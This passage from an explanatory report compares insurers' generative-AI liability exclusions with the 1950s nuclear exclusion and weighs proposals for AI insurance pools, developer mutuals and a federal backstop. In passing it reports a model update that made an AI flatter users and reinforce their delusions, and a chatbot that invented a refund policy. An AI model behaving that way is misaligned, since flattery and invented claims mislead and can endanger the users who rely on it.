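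The manufacturer might try to recover its loss from the model's supplier. But AI suppliers typically cap their liability at twelve months of the customer's fees, according to CSIS, and where some promise to pay customers' legal claims, the promises cover intellectual property, not injuries. Specialist AI insurance may not cover the manufacturer either. An endorsement from the insurer AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not users of third-party services. Testudo does the reverse and will not insure vendors that customise a foundation model for their own application, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A manufacturer that adapts a bought-in model could be ineligible for both.

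Any of the three firms may still have cover for harm that happened before its insurer added an exclusion. Many CGL policies are "occurrence-based", which means they pay for injuries that happen during the policy period even if the claim arrives years later.

### How the AI forms differ from the nuclear clause

In both cases, insurers had little loss history to price from and feared accumulation. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon says insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". The nuclear exclusion also protected the limited sums that insurers and reinsurers had committed to the pools, whereas the AI exclusions protect no such commitment. According to the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, CGL insurers do not currently price AI risk, so the exclusions mostly let them stop covering a risk they have not charged for.

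The evidence of AI losses under CGL policies is still thin. Insurers often cite the 978% growth in the cumulative number of American lawsuits involving generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but that growth presumably started from a very small base. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal that most AI litigation has concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities. Much of that would fall under other policies. Exceptions include the suit against OpenAI by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Still, insurers seem to be acting mainly on the losses they expect, as they did with reactors.

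The nuclear clause was much more precise than ISO's definition of generative AI. It listed installations and set thresholds in grams, whereas ISO's definition depends on what a system can do and has no threshold. The involvement of generative AI will also be harder to prove than radioactive contamination, which instruments can detect. An investigator may be unable to tell which figure in a building plan came from a chatbot.

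Vague wording also matters more in AI exclusions than it did in nuclear ones, because far more businesses use AI than handled nuclear material in 1958. In a 2026 survey of commercial contractors cited by Rosanes, 38% said AI had measurably affected their business, and the most common use was estimating costs. Insuraviews expects some insurers to move towards exclusions that don't apply to AI use the customer has disclosed and the insurer can audit. Such exclusions would be closer to the nuclear clause, which also has exceptions.

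Insurers also acted together much more closely in the 1950s, when the pools and their reinsurers spread much the same clause across the market. Today's insurers share a drafter, ISO, and seven of them account for more than 60% of the generative-AI filings that Insuraviews studied. Its presenters said this was "looking like a coordinated market adjustment". But ISO's forms are optional, and insurers that use them risk losing customers to those that don't. McMullin expects some companies to cover AI for an extra premium. This competition lets buyers shop around, which reactor operators could not do, but it also means that no group of insurers has promised to take the risk that the others drop.

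### The AI cover on sale

The nuclear and generative-AI exclusions differ most in what cover the customer has left. In 1958 a valve maker usually lost its ordinary cover for a reactor accident because the operator's pool policy already protected it. The heater manufacturer loses its cover for AI even if it has no other policy and could not buy one.

Affirmative cover, which names the risk it insures, does exist:

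- Munich Re has sold performance insurance for AI since 2018. The insurer and customer agree on a target, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the system falls short.
- Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers in the Lloyd's market in London, covers hallucinations, underperformance and regulatory violations, with limits of up to $25 million.
- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in San Francisco offers up to $50 million per customer.
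- Testudo, which launched its policy in January 2026, covers injury, property damage, defamation and financial loss caused by generative AI. Of the four, it comes closest to replacing what ISO's full exclusion removes.

The British insurer CFC instead added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing products in June 2026. Standalone AI policies cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, with limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. But Rosanes reported in August that no "admitted" product (one from an insurer licensed in the customer's state) replaced the excluded cover.

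These limits are small beside the nuclear pools' $60 million per plant, which would be roughly $700 million at 2026 prices. CSIS also contrasts them with lawsuits that run into billions of dollars. That comparison is relevant to the companies that develop the largest models, but a typical contractor or retailer would never buy $50 million of liability cover. Such a business is more likely to have trouble finding an insurer that will accept its use of AI, or to learn only after a claim that it needed such cover. Lack of demand is probably not the obstacle. In a 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more to have generative AI explicitly included.

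## Whether AI liability could be pooled or backed by the state

The specialist AI policies now on sale stop at about $50 million per customer. Several researchers want to go further and copy the nuclear arrangement, with a fund shared by the industry and a government promise above it. Their argument has four premises:

1. The largest losses would exceed what private insurers can pay.
2. One failure could lead to claims under many policies at once.
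3. Lawmakers can define the risk and trace it to a few companies.
4. Insurers or governments have a reason to act together.

All four held for reactors in 1957. For AI, much depends on whether the loss comes from a catastrophe caused by a leading developer or an everyday mistake by a business that uses its models.

### How much cover developers can buy

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon. Anthropic has agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's cover, and is paying it from its own funds. CSIS, which reports both figures, also quotes Aon's Kevin Kalinich saying that insurers do not yet have enough capacity for companies that supply the leading models. Both developers have reportedly considered a captive, an insurer that a company owns and funds to cover itself. A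 captive can buy some reinsurance, but otherwise it only sets aside money the company already had.

Anthropic's copyright settlement is weak evidence that the state needs to step in. Anthropic could afford it, and an insurer could exclude copyright claims while still covering accidents. A government guarantee matters only when damage exceeds both a developer's insurance and its assets. The smallest AI loss that CSIS lists is the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed after its chatbot invented a refund policy, and none of the listed losses appears to be more than the company concerned could pay.

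The first premise therefore rests on disasters that have not happened, such as an engineered pandemic or the collapse of critical infrastructure. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think that private insurers could manage losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain, and that governments would have to pay most of the cost beyond that. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. The report puts the health-related cost of Covid-19 in the United States at more than $10 trillion. No pool yet proposed would come near that sum, so a backstop would probably help most with losses from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars.

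### One failure and many claims

Suppose that 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through an AI error. Their insurer expects 100 losses a year, or $100 million. How much money it must keep ready depends on whether the errors are connected:

- If the errors are independent, there will almost always be between 70 and 130 losses, so $130 million is nearly always enough.
- If every firm uses the same model and one defect causes all the losses, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other year.

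The average cost is the same, but the shared defect requires more than 75 times as much capital. Real customers fall between these extremes. Three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused one of its models to flatter users and sometimes reinforce their delusions. The company withdrew the update a week later.

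The same report describes several things that reduce the danger: suppliers run different families of models that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a rival supplier's model ready as a backup, and frequent updates remove many defects quickly. But a backup helps only if somebody notices the failure, and an AI agent can appear to work normally while producing plausible wrong answers. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread across many systems, though none had caused a major loss by July 2026. Correlated failure is a reasonable fear, but nobody yet knows how large the correlation is.

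### Tracing the harm to a few companies

A reactor accident happens in one place, and the operator's pool policy protects every defendant, however many there are. A defective AI model comes from one developer but could do damage at thousands of separately insured businesses. An equivalent arrangement would move the cost from those businesses' policies to the developer's.

Trout and colleagues recommend part of this. They want insurers of ordinary businesses to exclude losses caused by failures at the companies supplying the models. To apply such an exclusion, a claims adjuster would have to separate the model's mistake from the customer's. That might mean rerunning the request on the model alone, checking any data the customer had added, and examining whether the customer's instructions caused the error. The report concedes that few claims would be large enough to justify the work. It would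 be simpler for one policy to cover a contractor's faulty estimate, whoever was at fault.

Catastrophes are a better fit because few companies can build the most capable models. After Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI acknowledged within five days that its models were responsible. But OpenAI was running those models itself. If a criminal downloads a model and uses it to attack a hospital, the developer may have no control over it. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse.

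CSIS contrasts roughly a hundred reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, with millions of business uses of AI. The comparison is fair for everyday harm, but it overstates the difficulty of a scheme limited to large developers.

### Reasons to act together

In the 1950s, insurers needed one another's capital and the reinsurers' consent, so they gave up the right to insure reactors alone. AI insurers have less reason to cooperate. Trout and colleagues complain that insurers in new markets keep their loss data private because they hope to price risks better than their rivals, although American law already lets them pool claims data. It would be hard to get insurers to share data while each can sell small AI policies profitably alone.

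The government's position is different too. In 1957 Congress got a reactor industry in return for its indemnity, whereas AI developers are already building and selling their models without government indemnity. Their customers may be more hesitant. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors, but most of those errors would be far too small to need a federal guarantee.

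Governments have also acted after disasters. Britain created Pool Re, a terrorism reinsurance pool, in 1993 after bombings in London, and the United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. In both cases, insurers or reinsurers were already withdrawing terrorism cover. An AI catastrophe could create the same pressure for state support, but that support would be for later events, and victims of the first would have to rely on whatever cover existed.

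A government could also back AI insurance as a form of industrial policy. CSIS reports that in March 2026 four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines for technology insurance that name AI as a priority and call for a national system of risk reserves. The United States has no such policy.

### Who would pay first, next and last

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes making developers liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove fault, and exclusive, so they could not sue anyone else. It would also be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance. Trout presents this as the nuclear model, but exclusive liability is closer to the Paris and Vienna conventions than to American law.

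In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes adding a government indemnity for losses too large to insure. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run.

Henson (2025), in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, also takes Price-Anderson as a model, but looks beyond the leading developers to products such as health-care risk tools and self-driving cars. The nuclear precedent gives less support for state backing of these products, because most accidents with either would be small enough for the insurers that already cover hospitals and drivers.

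The AIUC-led report favours a mutual through which the leading developers would insure one another, with conventional insurers paying first and the government last. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani and two AIUC colleagues argue that members with money at stake would enforce standards, review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. Trout is one of those colleagues, which partly explains why the proposals overlap.

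The main example offered for pooling AI liability is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by reactor operators. Its members must join an industry body that inspects their plants. After one utility's managers ignored warnings, that body raised them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. This is encouraging evidence that peer pressure can work. But the operators formed the mutual after Three Mile Island to cover their own losses, which in a meltdown include an expensive plant. A developer whose model injures outsiders might lose little property of its own, so an AI mutual would depend more on the law making the developer pay.

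CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop now but introduce it in stages, after a shared database provides better evidence of AI losses. It also recommends licensed private auditors for AI. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such auditors, sponsored the work.

| Proposal | Pays first | Pays next | Pays last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout: developer liability | Developer's compulsory insurance | No separate industry fund | Government indemnity, funded by developers' fees |
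| Trout and colleagues: developer mutual | Conventional insurers | The mutual, perhaps with help from bond investors | Government |
| CSIS: staged backstop | Private cover of about $500 million | Industry fund in the low tens of billions | Federal government |

Suppose a failure at one developer does $30 billion of insured damage, and the industry fund in the CSIS plan is $20 billion:

- private cover pays the first $0.5 billion;
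- the industry fund pays the next $20 billion;
- the federal government pays the remaining $9.5 billion.

With a fund of only $10 billion, the government would pay $19.5 billion. With a fund of $30 billion, it would pay nothing.

The plan borrows the idea of collecting money from the industry after an accident. A $20 billion bill split equally among 95 reactors would come to about $211 million each. Split equally among five AI developers, it would come to $4 billion each, or $5 billion each for the other four if the company that caused the disaster went bankrupt. The developers might also have to pay when they were least able to, since Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe could make investors pull out of AI suddenly. An AI fund would therefore be safer if members paid much of the money in advance.

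The federal layer resembles the original 1957 indemnity more than today's Price-Anderson system.

### Whether AI could follow cyber insurance instead

Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". According to CSIS, they point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to grow as one did for cyber insurance.

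Cyber insurance is the closest precedent so far for the AI exclusions, and it shows that exclusions can lead to a market without a pool. Cyber cover began in the late 1990s as narrow policies with low limits. Insurers then excluded digital losses from ordinary policies, and a separate market developed to cover them. Large breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers the data to price this cover. Premiums now total about $16 billion a year worldwide, without a general state guarantee (TRIA applies only to cyberattacks that the government certifies as terrorism).

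CSIS replies that AI insurers cannot wait 20 years, and that cyber losses are less correlated than AI losses because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to every company using the same software. This overstates the difference in correlation. The same paper cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage as an example of one fault hitting many companies at once, and cyber insurers have spent years modelling failures at the big cloud providers. AI losses may well be more correlated, but cyber insurers built a market despite facing the same kind of problem.

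Insurers built the cyber insurance market partly by keeping cover limited. Cyber policies pay only 28% of an insured business's losses in an average breach, according to Trout and colleagues. The cyber precedent therefore suggests that contractors and retailers will eventually be able to buy modest AI cover, but such cover would do little for the victims of a $30 billion catastrophe.

Cyber insurers also did little to improve security. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found in 2025 that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover, asked customers few searching questions, and arguably helped finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. Insurers eventually required basic protections such as a second login step, but Trout and colleagues think they could have done so before the 2020–2021 surge in ransomware if they had agreed on minimum standards earlier.

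Nuclear insurers seem to have estimated the risk of a serious incident better than the government did. By the 1970s they put the odds at about one in 400 per reactor-year, which a later study found to be roughly right, while a government report of the time put them at one in 20,000. Trout attributes much of the insurers' influence to the pool, since customers who disliked its safety demands could not switch to another insurer. That is a good argument for pooling AI developers' catastrophic risk, but such a pool would be a monopoly and might overcharge. Trout suggests regulating its premiums or letting developers form a mutual insurer.

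### Moral hazard and subsidy

A state guarantee could encourage moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage, in companies that already have reasons to hurry. In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout writes that the leading developers are in a "winner-take-most race" and argues that ordinary liability does too little to make them careful.

Trout answers that a cap need not make this worse, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If the cap is well above the developer's assets and insurance is compulsory, victims should get more than they would from an uncapped claim against a bankrupt company. The argument works only while the cap exceeds the company's worth, because a richer developer would be excused from paying for damage above the cap that it could afford to cover.

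Charging for the guarantee would reduce the subsidy. Trout and colleagues regard TRIA as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged moral hazard. Trout's indemnity fee would depend on the computing power used in training, much as the AEC's fee depended on a reactor's heat output. But if the fee depended on computing power alone, a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one. A fee based on inspections and tests would give developers a better reason to be careful, provided the tests were reliable.

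CSIS says that a backstop would cost nothing if it never triggered. Taxpayers would pay no claims in that case, but developers would still receive free protection, and some might take greater risks because of it.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would expand punitive damages rather than cap liability. A developer that narrowly avoided a catastrophe would then pay for the risk it had created, since a court might be unable to collect damages after an actual catastrophe. This would preserve developers' incentive to take care but make them harder to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) proposes selectively relaxing liability rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future self-driving cars.

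### Defining the event that triggers payment

A backstop also needs a rule for when it pays. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck's insurers cited an exclusion for acts of war to dispute about $1.4 billion of losses, and the two sides did not settle until January 2024. To avoid a similar dispute, CSIS wants the law to specify what kind of model failure is covered, how large the total losses must be, and which official certifies the event.

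Counting events would be especially difficult. Suppose a defect causes $30 billion of damage at thousands of businesses over 18 months. If the law treats the damage as one event, the layers pay as described above. If a court divides it into 100 separate events of $300 million each, every event falls below the $500 million of private cover, and neither the industry fund nor the government pays. This problem rarely arises under Price-Anderson because radiation from an accident has an identifiable source.

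A government could start by testing possible definitions on paper. The federal terrorism programme asks insurers to estimate their total losses from hypothetical attacks, such as a bomb in a shipping container that destroys much of a port. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes the same exercise for AI catastrophes. This would produce estimates rather than real loss data, but it would show where insurers disagree about what their policies cover and cost far less than a guarantee.

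### What Congress and the states have proposed

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require developers that build cutting-edge models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed auditor, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. For three years, it would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. CSIS mentions no insurance pool or government backstop in its description of the draft's audits, incident reports and fines, and it still treats a backstop as something for Congress to prepare.

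The administration has favoured light regulation, and CSIS finds no federal position on whether AI insurance should expand or contract. In late November, *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) still urged states to protect their citizens unless Congress acted.

Some states are changing liability without creating a fund. Connecticut passed a law in June that lets companies have licensed private auditors check their AI systems from July 2027 and use a passing result as evidence in court. A bill in Ohio, still in committee in August, would go further and presume that a company with a verified system is not liable for the harms the audit covered. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as concealing a material risk from the auditor. The Ohio bill would protect the company without the guaranteed fund that Price-Anderson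 pairs with its liability cap, leaving many victims with nobody to claim from.
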